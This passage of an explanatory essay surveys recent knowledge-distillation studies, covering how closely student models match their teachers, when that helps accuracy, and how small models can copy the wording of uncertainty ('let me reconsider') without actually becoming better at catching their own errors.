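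In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of training data. On photographs in 100 classes, students trained on a tenth of the images with the correct labels got 35% of test images right, while students trained on the teacher's probabilities for the same images got 61%. With all the images, they got 74% and 77%. Agreement with the teacher never reached 100%, but it rose most in the students that gained most from distillation. This qualifies Stanton and colleagues' finding that a closer match often fails to make a student more accurate. When there is little data, much of the benefit of distillation seems to come from matching the teacher.

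The link is weaker in language models. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. Small students matched a larger teacher's final answers on up to 94.5% of the problems in one arithmetic test. In that test, students that agreed more with their teachers tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.63). Student size may explain part of this, since larger students agreed less with their teachers. The similarity between a student's written reasoning and its teacher's was also almost unrelated to the student's accuracy.

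Distillation reliably brings students closer to their teachers. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studied networks that classify sprays of particles from collisions. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student had a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the same student trained alone, by more than half on average. On some inputs where the student trained alone did better than the teacher, distillation pulled the student toward the teacher's mistakes. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should treat distillation as a process that always loses something, and report the losses that matter for the student's intended use.

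Openness about doubt can also be lost. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to train small models to check their work and acknowledge uncertainty, using 1,085 examples written by larger models. An early evaluation showed a large gain, but it vanished when the same judge scored the trained and untrained models under identical conditions. The trained model had picked up phrases such as "let me reconsider", but when told that its first answer was wrong, it found the right one 7.5% of the time, down from 10.5% before training.

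A student of T could fail in the same way if it learned how often T says "I'm not sure" and what words T uses, but not when T says it. It would then attach warnings to some answers it knew and leave them off some of its guesses. A developer could discover this by testing the student on a few hundred new English questions, before trying any in Welsh.
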